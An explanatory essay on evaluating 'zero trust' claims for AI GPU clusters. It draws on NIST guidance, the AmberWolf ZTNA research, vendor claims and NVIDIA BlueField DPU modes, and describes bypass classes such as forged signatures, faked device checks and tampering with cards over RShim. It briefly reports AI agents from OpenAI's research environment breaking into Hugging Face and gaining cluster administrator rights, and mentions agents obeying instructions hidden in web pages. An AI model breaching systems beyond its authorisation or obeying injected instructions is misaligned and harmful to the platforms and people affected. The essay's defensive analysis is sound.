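# How to judge whether an AI compute environment is really zero trust

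## What zero trust requires and how an AI cluster is put together

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which being inside the network doesn't entitle a user or machine to any access. Every request for a file or service must pass a check of who is making it, what condition their machine is in, and whether the task requires that file or service. Perimeter security, the older approach, checks strictly at the network's boundary and trusts most of what is inside. The reference account of zero trust is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The reason it gives for moving away from perimeter security is that once attackers get through the perimeter, nothing hinders them from moving on to other machines.

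Companies that build and rent out AI clusters now call their own products zero trust. A cluster may hold thousands of accelerators, the chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that do AI calculations, and several customers, or tenants, may share it. Whether it qualifies as zero trust depends on where in the cluster the checks happen.

### One request through two designs

For example, a training job may need to open a model checkpoint, a file of weights saved partway through a run so that training can resume from that point.

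In a cluster that relies on a perimeter, the strict checks happen at login. An engineer logs in at a gateway with a password and a hardware token, reaches a login machine, and submits a job. The scheduler starts it on, say, sixteen servers that already have the shared file system attached, and the job opens a checkpoint by its path. In a common arrangement, the storage server receives a request from an address inside the cluster, with a user number supplied by the requesting server, and returns the file. Nothing checks whether the job needs that checkpoint. An intruder who has gained administrator rights on one of the sixteen servers, perhaps through a poisoned software package, can supply another user's number and read that person's checkpoints too.

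Under zero trust, the job starts with its own identity, a short-lived credential that ties it to a project and an owner. A policy enforcement point in front of the storage holds each request until a policy decision point decides whether to allow it. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023) lists factors that can inform the decision: the requester's identity and role, the device's health and credentials, the resource's sensitivity, the user's location, and whether the behaviour is consistent with past behaviour. For this job, the policy decision point checks whether the server is running the expected software, whether the project owns the checkpoint, and whether the job needs to write to the file or only read it. If the request satisfies the policy, the job gets an encrypted session to that checkpoint only, and the session closes when the job ends. If the job requests another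 team's checkpoint, the policy decision point checks that request separately and denies it.

Zero trust reduces the loss from an intrusion but doesn't eliminate it. Rose and colleagues concede that an attacker with valid credentials may be able to reach whatever the account is allowed to reach, so whoever takes over the job can read the job's own checkpoint.

NIST's zero trust design grants access per session, and the evaluation behind that access may have happened only "sometime recently". A job that reads at full speed for days therefore doesn't need a new access decision for every block of data, which would slow it severely. Encryption, however, has to process every byte.

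### The tenets, and who decides

The formal definition turns on access decisions for each request, with the least privilege that will do, on "a network viewed as compromised". Rose and colleagues break it into seven tenets. They offer these as an ideal, and accept that a given design may not carry out every one in full. Put in terms of a cluster, they come to this:

1. Every data source and computing service is a resource to protect. That covers the checkpoint store, and also the job queue and the monitoring database.
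2. The organisation secures all communication wherever it runs. Traffic between two servers in the same rack gets the same treatment as traffic from the internet.
3. Access comes one resource and one session at a time. Getting into the job queue does not open the storage.
4. Policy is dynamic. It takes in the identity of the requester and the observable state of the requesting machine, and may take in behaviour and surroundings, such as the hour or a reported attack.
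5. The organisation monitors the integrity and condition of all its machines and trusts none of them inherently.
6. Authentication and authorisation come before access, and continue during it.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its machines, network and traffic, and uses it to improve the policy.

The third tenet includes least privilege. NVIDIA (2026), in its requirements for the cloud companies that supply it with GPU capacity, defines this as granting only the permissions, scope of resources and duration that a function needs. People tend to forget duration. A credential that never expires fits this definition poorly, even if it gives access to only one checkpoint.

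The policy decision point has two parts in NIST's scheme. A policy engine makes and logs each access decision. A policy administrator carries it out by issuing the session credential and instructing the enforcement point to open or close the path. These components communicate over a control plane, which ordinary machines should not be able to reach directly, while the job's own data travels over a separate data plane. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement concentrates risk. Anyone who can edit the engine's rules can grant themselves access, and a compromised administrator component can open paths that the policy forbids.

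The engine can also compare a request with the requester's history. NIST's example is a personnel clerk who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and suddenly asks for more than 100. A training job that has read one checkpoint since Monday and then requests forty would be similarly unusual. This check is one of the few defences left when the credentials are genuine.

The location of the enforcement point matters most when judging a cluster, because it can't apply policy to anything beyond it. NIST calls everything past that point an implicit trust zone, and compares it to an airport where passengers and staff are screened once and then move around the departure area, all trusted to the same degree. A zero trust design moves the screening closer to each gate. If a cluster has three thousand servers behind a single gateway, they all sit in one large implicit trust zone, however good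 the gateway is.

The other half of the idea is assume breach, which means designing and testing as if an attacker already controls something inside. The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how much damage an attacker can do with what is reachable from a minor service. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes how AI agents from OpenAI's research environment got in through a service that processes datasets in July 2026. One malicious file made a worker machine reveal its credentials and source code, and another let the agents run their own code on such machines. Thirteen hours later they had administrator rights over several clusters. According to the paper, Hugging Face had no policy in force there to reject programs that requested special privileges on their host machine.

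### The parts of a cluster

AI clusters descend from scientific supercomputers, and NIST treats them that way. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues) gave supercomputers a reference architecture, which Guo (2024) summarises as four zones: access, management, computing and data storage. The draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) takes the same approach to AI data centres. The zones are a useful starting point, but they direct attention to what crosses from one zone to another, while zero trust also covers what happens between two machines in the same zone.

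An AI cluster is built from hosts, or nodes, which are servers with ordinary processors and typically eight accelerators each. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, part of a published cluster design, describes a full build of 576 such nodes, or 4,608 GPUs. The nodes are connected by four networks, which Cisco, a seller of switches for these clusters, calls the frontend, backend, storage and out-of-band management networks. NVIDIA's design has the same four under slightly different names.

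Users and outside services reach the cluster over the frontend network. In NVIDIA's design, this network also connects the services that manage the cluster, including the scheduler Slurm, which queues jobs and assigns them to hosts, and Kubernetes, which places programs packaged as containers on machines and keeps them running. Because users and management services share this network, a network boundary alone will not keep them apart, and the services have to check each request themselves.

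The backend network carries traffic between accelerators during a job. It is often InfiniBand, a fast alternative to Ethernet. Oracle runs InfiniBand clusters whose tenants have full administrator rights on their hosts. It explains that every packet carries a 16-bit partition key and that partitions work much like Ethernet's virtual networks (VLANs). Oracle also found that isolation able to withstand such tenants required controls that InfiniBand did not provide out of the box. A partition key identifies a group of devices, not the job or person behind a packet, so the hosts in one partition form a single implicit trust zone unless something else checks them. NVIDIA's requirements go beyond partitions to include encryption and mutual authentication on all traffic, including traffic between servers.

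Storage has its own fast network in many designs, because reading training data and writing checkpoints would otherwise compete with everything else.

Users should never see the out-of-band management network, which connects the management ports of servers, switches, storage and power units. On each server it leads to the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that works below the operating system and can restart the machine or replace its firmware. NVIDIA's design also manages the InfiniBand backend over this network, so an intruder who reaches it has a path towards the settings that keep tenants apart on the backend. In the same design, the frontend and management networks share physical switches and are separated by VXLAN, a method of running several virtual networks over one set of cables. This is an acceptable design, but the separation depends on configuration, so anyone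 who can change the configuration can remove it.

Many hosts also contain a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor cores, memory and Linux system. Operators like DPUs because the card can enforce firewall rules and tenant isolation outside the host that the tenant controls. Whether the host can access the card's internals depends on the DPU's operating mode.

Monitoring collects logs and measurements from every layer. These records provide the data that the seventh tenet requires, and they also contain information about every tenant.

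Control over these parts is split, and the split varies with the contract. NVIDIA asks its suppliers for a written shared responsibility model that assigns each layer to the provider or the tenant. In a rented cluster the usual division looks like this:

| Part | Who normally controls it | What an intruder gains by controlling it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts and accelerators | The customer, often with full administrator rights; with virtual machines, the operator keeps the layer beneath | The jobs and data on that host, and a place to start from |
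| Frontend network | The operator; the customer sets filtering rules for its own part | Paths to login machines and services |
| Backend network | The operator | Paths to other hosts, possibly other tenants' |
| Storage | The operator, unless the customer runs its own storage software on rented servers | Checkpoints and training data |
| Scheduler or Kubernetes control plane | The operator if it sells a managed service; otherwise the customer | The ability to run programs on any host it governs |
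| Management network and BMCs | The operator | Control of servers beneath their operating systems |
| DPUs | The operator | The rules that separate tenants |
| Monitoring | The operator for hardware and networks; the customer for its own jobs | A map of the cluster and of who uses it |

A company that owns its cluster controls everything in the table. By contrast, Nanos and colleagues report that leading AI laboratories rent bare metal, meaning whole servers without the operator's software on top, and generally leave the operator with read-only access. Whoever controls the BMCs can still bypass that restriction from below the operating system.

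### Who is in a position to judge

The operator sees the most, though it has a commercial interest in how the environment is judged. It has the switch configurations, the BMCs, the DPU settings and the access records of its own staff, who are also subjects that a zero trust policy should cover. NVIDIA requires its suppliers to have two authorised people take part in any high-risk action on production systems, and an operator can check whether its own systems enforce that. It can't easily see inside a customer's hosts. NVIDIA wants providers to monitor their infrastructure without placing software in tenants' workloads, and on bare metal the operator may not know whether every job in a tenant's cluster runs under one all-powerful account.

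A customer can usefully test a cluster from an intruder's position. With administrator rights on a rented host, it can look for neighbours on each network, try to reach management ports and compare software versions with published security bulletins. NVIDIA's requirements entitle the tenant to firmware versions, console output from at least the past day, and an export of audit logs, which the provider must keep for at least 30 days. A smaller customer may have to negotiate for the same access. A scan of the backend that finds no other tenant doesn't prove isolation, because the customer may have been alone on the fabric at the time. Nanos and colleagues, who test rented clusters as tenants, also interview providers and their customers about networking, storage, firmware and the software that manages the machines, because a tenant can't learn about those choices just by logging in.

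An outside assessor sees only what the contract and the operator allow, and only during the engagement. An assessor with both a tenant account and the operator's configurations can have the best view of the three, because they can attempt something from inside and look up which rule stopped it. An assessor who gets only self-graded answers can have the worst, because they see only what the operator reports. NVIDIA, for example, tests its suppliers' compliance where it has a test, and relies on self-grading and review where it has none.

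### A perimeter can be the right choice

A cluster that falls short of zero trust is not necessarily insecure. Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeters "for an indefinite period", and their document includes a variant with one gateway in front of a whole enclave, a group of resources behind a common boundary. Speed is also a constraint. NIST (2026), which adapts 60 of its standard security controls to high-performance computing, including systems that train AI models, calls high performance a fundamental requirement. Haddock (2025), writing for a security vendor in *Challenges and Tradeoffs of Zero Trust Architecture in High Performance Computing*, weighs the risk that zero trust removes against its financial cost and the loss of performance.

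Suppose twenty researchers have a cluster to themselves, all work on one model, and all may read every checkpoint of it. Checks between their jobs would separate people who already share everything, so the money might be better spent on a strong boundary, a management network that only a few administrators can enter, and close monitoring of outbound data. With this design, one compromised server should be counted as the loss of the whole model. Researchers whose operator tells them this can keep unrelated work elsewhere and set their alarms on outbound data. If the operator instead sells them the same cluster as zero trust, they may reasonably put a second project on it, believing that a break-in to one project would not affect the other.

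## How the meaning of zero trust shifted and how to read a vendor's claim

### From an untrusted network to a product label

The phrase "zero trust" is older than the security model. Virtualization Review's *After Vendor Hype, Forrester Publishes Its Own Definition of 'Zero Trust'* (2022) repeats an account that Stephen Paul Marsh coined it in a 1994 doctoral thesis. Rose and colleagues identify a forerunner of the idea in the Jericho Forum, an industry group that in 2004 publicised the weakness of relying on a single static defence around a large network.

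John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, gave "zero trust" its modern meaning in *No More Chewy Centers* (2010). He objected to networks built like an M&M, with a hard shell and a soft middle. His main example was Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to American credit bureaus. Cummings had the clients' passwords and sold credit reports to a criminal group for $60 each. He left the job in 2000, but a laptop he had programmed kept downloading reports until 2002, and the thieves stole about 30,000 identities. A stricter boundary would have done little to prevent the thefts, because the passwords were valid.

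Kindervag drew three rules from such cases: secure every resource wherever the request comes from, strictly enforce least privilege, and inspect and log all traffic. He noted that firewalls came with one port labelled "trusted" and another "untrusted", and wanted administrators to treat both as untrusted. This version of zero trust covers traffic between two servers in the same rack of a GPU cluster.

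When Forrester published a free definition in January 2022, its analysts David Holmes and Jess Burn admitted that the original zero trust papers had been behind a paywall for over a decade, during which "only Forrester clients and every security vendor in the world had access". They blamed the vendors for shaping the story to suit themselves. Kindervag himself joined a vendor, the firewall seller Palo Alto Networks, in 2017, according to the company. The identity company Okta now offers Forrester's definition in exchange for the reader's contact details, and its *Forrester Report* page says that marketing hype has co-opted the term.

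Google had meanwhile built a version for its own staff. Ward (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, announced that the company was removing its privileged internal network and moving its corporate applications to the internet. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016), in *BeyondCorp*, describe an inventory that drew on more than 15 data sources to track the state of every device. A program used those records to assign each device a trust tier, and each application required a minimum tier. When an employee opened an application, a gateway queried a central engine, which checked the device's tier and the user's credentials against the policy. A laptop without a critical security patch might reach only the services needed to repair it.

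BeyondCorp resembles the decision and enforcement points that NIST later described, but its scope is narrower than Kindervag's. Osborn and colleagues describe its goal as improving how employees and their devices reach internal applications, which excludes traffic between two servers in a data centre. A GPU cloud could copy BeyondCorp, check every engineer each time they opened a tool, and still let sixteen servers share a file system without checking their access.

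By 2020 the term had spread well beyond either version. Rose and colleagues invited vendors to present their products and found that the industry had no agreed terms, which made it hard for government agencies to write purchasing requirements. Their tenets were an attempt at a neutral vocabulary. NIST later drafted a companion text for cloud applications. Tetrate, a vendor whose engineer co-wrote that draft, describes the draft's core concept as "identity-based segmentation", which means separating services by identity instead of network address.

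The principles of zero trust have changed little. Kindervag's three rules are easy to recognise in NIST's seven tenets, and *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025), from the professional body ISC2, argues that his report could have appeared word for word in 2025. The change is in how much of a network people apply the principles to. A seller can truthfully use the label for how engineers log in, and a buyer can take it to cover everything that happens afterwards.

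### One gateway in front of a whole cluster

NIST's text makes this misunderstanding easier. In its basic design, the gateway that enforces policy sits directly in front of each resource. In the enclave-based variant, it sits at the boundary of a group of resources. Rose and colleagues give the example of an on-site data centre, and also describe putting an entire private cloud behind one gateway. They offer the variant for older applications that can't communicate with a gateway of their own, and for groups of services that usually serve a single business function. They note that the gateway may be unable to protect each resource individually, and that users may be able to see resources they have no right to access.

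An operator could therefore put a whole GPU cluster behind one gateway, check each engineer's identity and laptop there, let all the servers inside trust each other, and cite the page where NIST describes this layout. The citation would be accurate but would leave out other parts of the document. Rose and colleagues want the zone behind a gateway to be as small as possible. Their first assumption for any organisation planning a zero trust network is that the private network as a whole is not an implicit trust zone. Its machines should authenticate all connections and encrypt all traffic, as if an attacker were present.

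The variant also suits a cluster used by twenty researchers who work on one model, since they come close to a single business function. It suits a GPU cloud with forty customers much less well, because the customers don't share a function and one gateway in front of all forty would not separate them from each other.

There is no official answer to whether a cluster as a whole is genuinely zero trust. NIST's *Architecture and Builds*, part of a guide to working example systems, describes zero trust architecture as a set of guiding ideas rather than technical specifications "that can be complied with", so a cluster can't pass or fail it. Forrester's 2022 definition likewise has no end state at which an organisation has finished. But someone can find out in an afternoon whether a job on one server can open another project's checkpoint.

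### The complaint about marketing, and a defence of the buzzword

Holmes, who works at the firm that launched the idea of zero trust, is a harsh critic of how it is marketed. SC Media, relaying a VentureBeat report, quotes him as saying that "precious few" technologies are specific to zero trust. He names zero-trust network access (ZTNA), which connects staff to individual internal applications; microsegmentation, which divides a network into small zones with rules between them; and tools that control privileged accounts. In his view, identity management and disk encryption can support zero trust but are not themselves zero trust. As a rule of thumb, he considers a product zero trust only if the vendor designed it to be.

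That rule excludes an old firewall relabeled as zero trust. It is less useful for AI infrastructure, where most products are recent and any vendor can claim to have designed for zero trust from the start. It also doesn't cover how the buyer uses the product.

A second Forrester post, *Zero Trust Is Not A Security Solution; It’s A Strategy*, addresses that gap. It argues that nobody can buy zero trust, because "Vendors enable Zero Trust; they are not Zero Trust itself." Forrester advises buyers to ask where a product fits in Forrester's own framework and to worry if the vendor can't say. Forrester has an interest here, since it sells advice, but the point holds for a cluster. No storage gateway ships with a policy specifying which project owns which checkpoint, so someone has to write that policy and keep it up to date.

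Forrester also published a defense of the buzzword, *OK, Zero Trust Is An RSA Buzzword*. In it, an analyst recalls a man at the RSA security conference telling him that zero trust was a sales pitch. He replied that so was everything else at the show. The analyst thought the buzz was healthy for the time being because it had vendors and customers asking about strategy and was producing a shared vocabulary. He thought it would become harmful if the industry used the term only to sell equipment, or if customers never spoke up about what zero trust should look like.

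Healthy and harmful uses of the term "zero trust" can sound alike. In *How to bluff your way into Zero Trust*, a 2025 talk at a hacker event, Peter van Eijk, who teaches zero trust for a living and believes in it, offered to show how to "rebrand and review" existing work as progress. An operator that already isolates its tenants and issues short-lived credentials can honestly describe both as steps towards zero trust, but an operator that has renamed its login gateway will use much the same words. I expect the buzzword to do some good where it leads someone to check or change a system, and very little where it only changes the marketing.

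### What AmberWolf broke, and whether it matters for the architecture

Holmes counts ZTNA among the few technologies that deserve the label, but the label doesn't guarantee that a ZTNA product is zero trust. The training organisation SANS tried out five leading products for its white paper *Evaluating Zero Trust Network Access* and found that many solutions fall short of proper zero trust despite bold marketing.

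Cash and Warren (2025) went further and attacked the products in *Zero Trust, Total Bust*, a talk at the DEF CON 33 hacker conference. They work for the British security firm AmberWolf, which spent seven months researching products from Zscaler, Netskope and Check Point. In a typical ZTNA product, a program on the employee's laptop connects to the vendor's cloud service, which checks the user and the device and then opens a path to the permitted application. The vendor's service acts as a policy decision point for thousands of companies at once.

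Network World's *DEF CON research takes aim at ZTNA, calls it a bust* lists what they found:

- When an employee logs in, the employer's identity provider sends Zscaler a signed statement of who they are. Zscaler's server checked that a signature was there, but didn't check it against the identity provider's public key. An attacker could forge a statement and attach an invalid signature.
- Netskope's enrolment service asked for no authentication. Anyone with an organisation's leaked key and a valid email address could register a device. An older Netskope bypass, public since April 2024, still worked against some customers in August 2025.
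- Check Point's client program contained fixed encryption keys. They protected diagnostic logs that customers had uploaded to support, and those logs held login tokens with a life of 30 days.
- On all the major platforms, the researchers' tools could fake the device checks. The products looked for antivirus software, a firewall and disk encryption, and the tools supplied the right answers.

Cash described the products as "always trust, never verify". WA SOC's *Zscaler Critical Vulnerability* (2025), an advisory from the Western Australian government's security centre, rates the severity of the Zscaler flaw at 9.6 out of 10, though the centre had no reports of attackers using it on the state's networks. Zscaler issued a first patch within four hours, withdrew it because of compatibility problems, and then released a permanent one.

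Forrester's *Is Zero Trust Canceled?* replies that "total bust" is overblown. It argues that the bugs are of the same kinds found in other software, and that they don't discredit the principles of zero trust any more than defective steel discredits the principles behind skyscrapers. It also says that AmberWolf didn't break into thousands of VPNs, despite what the talk's subtitle suggests, although an attack on that scale would have been possible. But it makes the important concession that customers still trust the vendor's system to enforce policy reliably and to be mostly free of serious defects, and that AmberWolf showed both kinds of trust failing.

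The steel comparison fits some of the flaws. Zscaler's missing signature check was a failure to authenticate before granting access. NIST's sixth tenet requires that authentication, so the remedy was to follow the existing architecture.

The faked device checks are harder to dismiss because they exploit a weakness in a common way of building zero trust, which patching one vendor's bug won't remove. Zero trust takes the requesting machine's condition into account, but it also assumes that an attacker may control that machine. If the machine reports on its own condition, the attacker can fake the report, and a better reporting program only makes faking it more work. The evidence has to come from outside the attacker's control, such as from a server-side check or signed hardware evidence.

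Attackers also look for the weakest component. AmberWolf found a way around authentication in all three vendors' products, so an architect should plan for the ZTNA product to fail. How much damage a failure does depends on how the customer has set up the systems behind it. If a forged login opens every internal application, the customer has a perimeter enforced in the vendor's cloud. The attacker gets much less if the applications and storage make their own checks. AmberWolf's advice to customers includes segmenting the network independently of the ZTNA product, which is standard zero trust practice.

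So the research refutes the belief that a company gets zero trust by buying ZTNA, but it doesn't refute the architecture itself. The architecture hasn't been proven either. In 2020, Rose and colleagues still listed what a successful break-in looks like under zero trust as an open research question, and wrote that no one had yet developed ways to measure its success over older strategies.

In an AI cluster, a ZTNA product normally controls how engineers get into the cluster. A training job that requests a checkpoint is already inside, so the product never handles the request. An operator can therefore have an excellent ZTNA product and no checks on requests between its servers.

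### Five questions that make a claim checkable

Forrester analyst Tope Olufon called declaring zero trust without testing "a lie" in the title of an October 2025 post, listed on Forrester's *Zero Trust Model* page. But a vendor's claim of "zero-trust AI infrastructure" is too vague to test until the vendor answers five questions.

1. *Whom does the operator distrust?* The candidates include outsiders, other tenants, a hijacked job that belongs to the same tenant, and the operator's own administrators. Many designs distrust other tenants and trust every administrator.
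2. *Which resource does the check protect?* "The network" is too broad. The checkpoint store, the scheduler and the BMCs each need their own answer.
3. *Where does the decision happen, and what carries it out?* If a program on the host enforces the rule and the tenant has administrator rights on that host, an intruder there may be able to switch it off.
4. *What share of machines and requests does it cover?* In the first phase of BeyondCorp, Google applied its new policy to untrusted devices and left enforcement unchanged for devices on privileged networks. Anyone at Google could have truthfully said that the system was running. Google later gave every exception an owner and an expiry date, and a vendor that has done the same can simply hand over the list.
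5. *Is it on by default?* AmberWolf tells customers to activate server-side device checks where the vendor supports them, which implies that a customer can pay for the stronger check and not be using it.

The answers should fit into a sentence or two. For the training job and its checkpoint, they might read: "A job from one project, even with administrator rights on its server, cannot open another project's checkpoints, because a gateway in front of the storage refuses the request. This holds on all 576 servers as delivered." A tester can start such a job, request another project's checkpoint and look for the refusal in the gateway's log, and if even one such request succeeds, the statement is false.

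If a vendor doesn't answer one of the questions, the buyer should read the claim as not covering that point until the vendor does. Marketing pages are short, so the control may still exist and be described only in the technical manual.

### NVIDIA's advice to buy the network with the platform

NVIDIA's *What Infrastructure Belongs in a Zero-Trust Multitenant AI Network?*, last updated in August 2026, is a page of purchasing advice. NVIDIA tells readers to "buy the network as part of the AI platform", starting with its Spectrum-X switches and ConnectX network cards, and then to make its BlueField DPUs the enforcement point for security and isolation.

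NVIDIA's page is strongest on where enforcement happens. A rule on a DPU can stay in force even if a tenant has full rights on the server, provided the operator has configured the card that way. One of the card's settings has "zero trust" in its name, but having the card doesn't mean it is in that setting. The page is vaguer about who decides the rules, and mentions only software for automating policy.

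A buyer has to guess the answers to the other questions. NVIDIA mentions teams, customers and workloads that share a cluster, so presumably those are the ones to distrust, but it doesn't mention the operator's administrators. It promises policy "across every tenant boundary", which covers the boundary between two customers but not the one between two jobs that belong to the same customer. It doesn't say whether any of this is on when the equipment arrives. Attestation, key management and logging come last in the shopping list, under operational tooling, although a policy decision point can't judge a machine's condition without the kind of evidence attestation provides.

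NVIDIA recommends ConnectX cards for the fast AI network and BlueField cards for enforcement. If these are separate cards in the same host, traffic that leaves through the ConnectX card doesn't pass through the BlueField card. Something else then has to enforce isolation on that network, and a buyer should ask what it is.

NVIDIA says that a shared AI environment "cannot rely on off-the-shelf" data centre networking, but gives no test results or comparison to support this. It sells the alternative, so it has a commercial interest in the claim. Rose and colleagues found in 2020 that no vendor offered a complete zero trust solution, and doubted that buying everything from one vendor was desirable, because of the risk of lock-in.

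A checkable version of the advice might read: "A tenant with administrator rights on its host cannot reach another tenant's host over the frontend, storage or backend network, because a named card or switch drops the traffic, on every host, as shipped." NVIDIA may well be able to support much of that claim, but it hasn't done so on this page.

### Introl's 100 percent

Introl, which offers GPU infrastructure services, claims in its guide *Network Security for GPU Clusters* that Kubernetes network policies at Spotify prevented 100% of container escape attempts "from compromising other workloads". Network policies can't stop container escapes, but a hurried reader will conclude from this wording that they do.

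A Kubernetes network policy controls which containers may exchange network traffic. In a container escape, a program breaks out of its container and gains control of the host, for example through a flaw in the operating system or because someone gave the container too many privileges. The escape needn't involve traffic between containers, so the policy may not stop it. An intruder who controls the host can read the other containers' files and memory directly. They can often change the host's traffic rules too, because software on the host usually enforces them.

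Policies elsewhere in the cluster are still worth having because they can block the intruder's connections to containers on other hosts. But they can't explain a figure of 100% for all other workloads, which would require either that no host ran more than one workload or that something else stopped the escapes.

Introl gives no source for the claim. The guide ends with eight general references, none of them about Spotify, and misdates NIST's 2020 text to 2024. Introl also doesn't state how many attempts there were, over what period, or who counted them. The guide gives the same perfect score, also unsourced, to Netflix, Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft, each against a different kind of attack. It opens with another unsourced claim, that models worth $450 million were stolen from 3,000 GPUs at Alibaba. I'd give none of these figures any weight.

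Introl's guide also misstates a default. In standard Kubernetes, containers accept traffic from any project until someone writes a policy that covers them. The guide says that namespace isolation (a namespace is Kubernetes's way of grouping one project's containers) prevents communication between projects by default, so a reader who trusted it might never write that policy.

Much of the guide's general advice is sound, including mutual authentication and short-lived credentials. To support the Spotify claim, Introl would need to report a test in which someone deliberately took control of a host and counted the workloads they could reach on that host and on others.

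### The extension to AI agents

By 2026 vendors and commentators were also applying the term to AI agents, programs that use a language model to do tasks on a company's systems. Alspach (2026), in *Zscaler CEO On Why Zero Trust Is The Real ‘Foundation’*, reports Jay Chaudhry's view that communication between agents should rest on zero trust, which his company sells. Duby (2026), in *AI Is Breaking the Boundaries of Zero Trust*, wants the principles to cover data and models too, and Lasky (2026), in *Executive Q&A*, presents agents as "digital insiders". Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *What is Beyond Zero?*, describes a successor term, "Beyond Zero", as a Google-backed trend. In *ゼロトラストはAI時代でも有効か*, a Japanese article on Kindervag's new book, 三村 (2026) reports that Kindervag sees no need for new principles even though AI makes attacks faster, and that he stresses containment after a break-in.

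NIST's definition already included software among the requesters, so the extension is reasonable, but it makes deciding whom to distrust harder. An agent that has followed a malicious instruction hidden in a web page makes its next request with valid credentials from an approved machine, so a check on identity alone will let it through.

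## What NVIDIA's "zero-trust mode" for network cards does and does not show

NVIDIA's BlueField network cards have a zero-trust mode that stops a server's administrator from controlling the card inside it. GPU clouds also cite these cards to support broader claims. For example, CoreWeave's *Building for What's Next* links a BlueField card in every node to a "bare-metal, zero-trust design". CoreWeave may well use the zero-trust mode, but that mode isn't the default on any BlueField model.

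### Two modes trust the host and one does not

NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes three ways to run a BlueField card, whose built-in computer uses Arm processor cores.

In NIC (network interface card) mode, the Arm cores of a BlueField-3 are inactive, the card works as an ordinary adapter, and the host is trusted.

In DPU mode, the Arm cores control the adapter. All traffic between the host and the network passes through a virtual switch run by software on those cores. The software can inspect the first packet of a new connection, then write a rule that lets the card's hardware forward the rest at full speed. But the host is still trusted by default, so its administrator can update the card's firmware and change its mode.

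DPU mode with zero trust handles traffic in the same way as the default DPU mode, but the host can no longer manage the card. The operator has to manage it through the Arm cores or through the card's own BMC, which is separate from the server's. Zero-trust mode therefore protects the operator's existing rules from the host they apply to, but adds no rules about which machines may communicate. A cluster whose cards are still in the default mode can pass every test of tenant isolation and still lose that isolation if someone on a host tampers with a card.

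NVIDIA ships BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 DPUs in DPU mode with the host trusted. It ships BlueField-3 SuperNICs, a version of the card for backend traffic, in NIC mode. Trusting the host makes sense where one team runs both the servers and the cards. NVIDIA's *DPF User Guides*, which cover its software for managing the cards, include instructions for both trusted hosts and zero trust. Trusted hosts join the Kubernetes cluster that manages the cards, which is convenient for administrators, while zero trust keeps the servers outside that cluster.

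### The five restrictions

Zero-trust mode can take five things away from the host:

- *The RShim interface.* This is a private management connection between the host and the card. According to NVIDIA's *SoC Management Interface (RShim)*, it supports installing software on the card, resetting its Arm cores and retrieving its logs.
- *Firmware flashing.* The host can no longer write new firmware to the card.
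- *Port ownership.* The host can't make itself the owner of the card's network port, roughly the role with the right to change the port's settings.
- *The tracer.* The host can't take control of this debugging facility, which records what the card's firmware is doing.
- *Hardware counters.* The host can't read the counts of traffic through the physical port, which may include traffic that isn't the host's own.

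RShim and firmware flashing matter most, since either can let the host replace software on the card. NVIDIA's *mlxprivhost* documents the tool that applies the restrictions from the card's side. It has one command to restrict the host and separate options for RShim, the tracer, the counters and port ownership. Because an operator can apply the restrictions individually, a card described as "restricted" may still lack one of them.

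The restrictions can also be set through the BlueField-3 card's BMC, with the same complication. NVIDIA's *NIC Subsystem Management* lists an overall level, "Privileged" by default, and a set of detailed permissions, which override the level where the two conflict. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the level is "Privileged" but the host is denied access to the card's flash memory. The BMC will not change the level to "Restricted" while certain permissions, including firmware updates, are explicitly enabled. Even so, an auditor should ask for the individual permissions as well as the level.

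### When the tenant is the host's administrator

Nanos and colleagues point out that the tenant on rented bare metal is often the host administrator, whom NVIDIA's default treats as trusted even though the provider bought the card to contain the tenant. The problem is smaller with virtual machines, but an intruder who broke out of one could take over the host administrator's role.

If RShim is open, an intruder who gains administrator rights on one of the sixteen servers running a training job also has a private connection to the card that enforces the provider's firewall rules. According to Nanos and colleagues, that connection gives access to the virtual switch that keeps tenants' networks apart, its tables of traffic rules, and the firmware.

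The testers also cite CVE-2025-23299, a published flaw in a management interface of BlueField and ConnectX cards that may let a highly privileged local user run their own code. They infer that the flaw involves RShim, but the public advisory doesn't name RShim as the faulty part. The design problem would remain even if NVIDIA had fixed every bug, because RShim is designed to manage the card.

How far the damage could spread depends on what else separates the tenants. NVIDIA's *FAQs* for NVIDIA Infra Controller (NICo), its software for running GPU clouds, explain that NICo enforces tenant isolation on the frontend Ethernet network entirely on the cards, without needing to change the switches. This makes it easy to move a server from one tenant to another, but the switches may provide no second check. An intruder who controlled a card might then be able to get traffic into another tenant's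 network unless the operator had added its own barrier.

NICo is at least designed for a hostile host. The first principle in NVIDIA's *Overview* of the software is "The machine is untrustworthy", while the card's factory setting is based on the opposite assumption. A provider that runs NICo as intended is therefore in a better position than one that leaves the same cards on their factory setting.

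Nobody has published a good estimate of how many providers do the latter. Nanos and colleagues looked for the RShim connection from inside rented environments and found it on at least one misconfigured host. They had made this check only in initial tests at "only a handful of providers", not at all 25 in their wider testing, and they don't say how many hosts they checked. One case shows that a provider can hand over a server in this state, but it is far too little to estimate how often that happens. The researchers don't describe using the connection to alter a card.

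### Why reinstalling the server does not clean the card

When a tenant leaves, a careful provider wipes the server's disks and installs a fresh operating system. The network card's firmware and Arm operating system are stored on the card, so they survive the wipe. If the card trusts the host, the host can install a new operating system on it through RShim, which is a normal procedure that NVIDIA documents. A malicious tenant could install a compromised system this way and then return the server. The next tenant would get a clean server connected to the network through a compromised card. Nanos and colleagues recommend that providers close RShim or restrict what the host can do with it, and reinstall the card's operating system and firmware between tenants.

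NVIDIA's procedure is less thorough on the second point. In *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup*, NICo moves the card's networking back to the administrators' network, erases the server's disks, checks that the server will overwrite its memory, and cleans up the InfiniBand settings. The operator is also supposed to verify the card's restricted mode and check that the firmware versions match the site's standard. Reflashing the firmware is an extra manual step, only for sites whose policy requires it. According to *DPU Lifecycle Management*, NICo reinstalls a card's operating system when its network firmware is out of date, when its health can't be recovered, or when an operator requests it, but a change of tenant doesn't trigger a reinstall.

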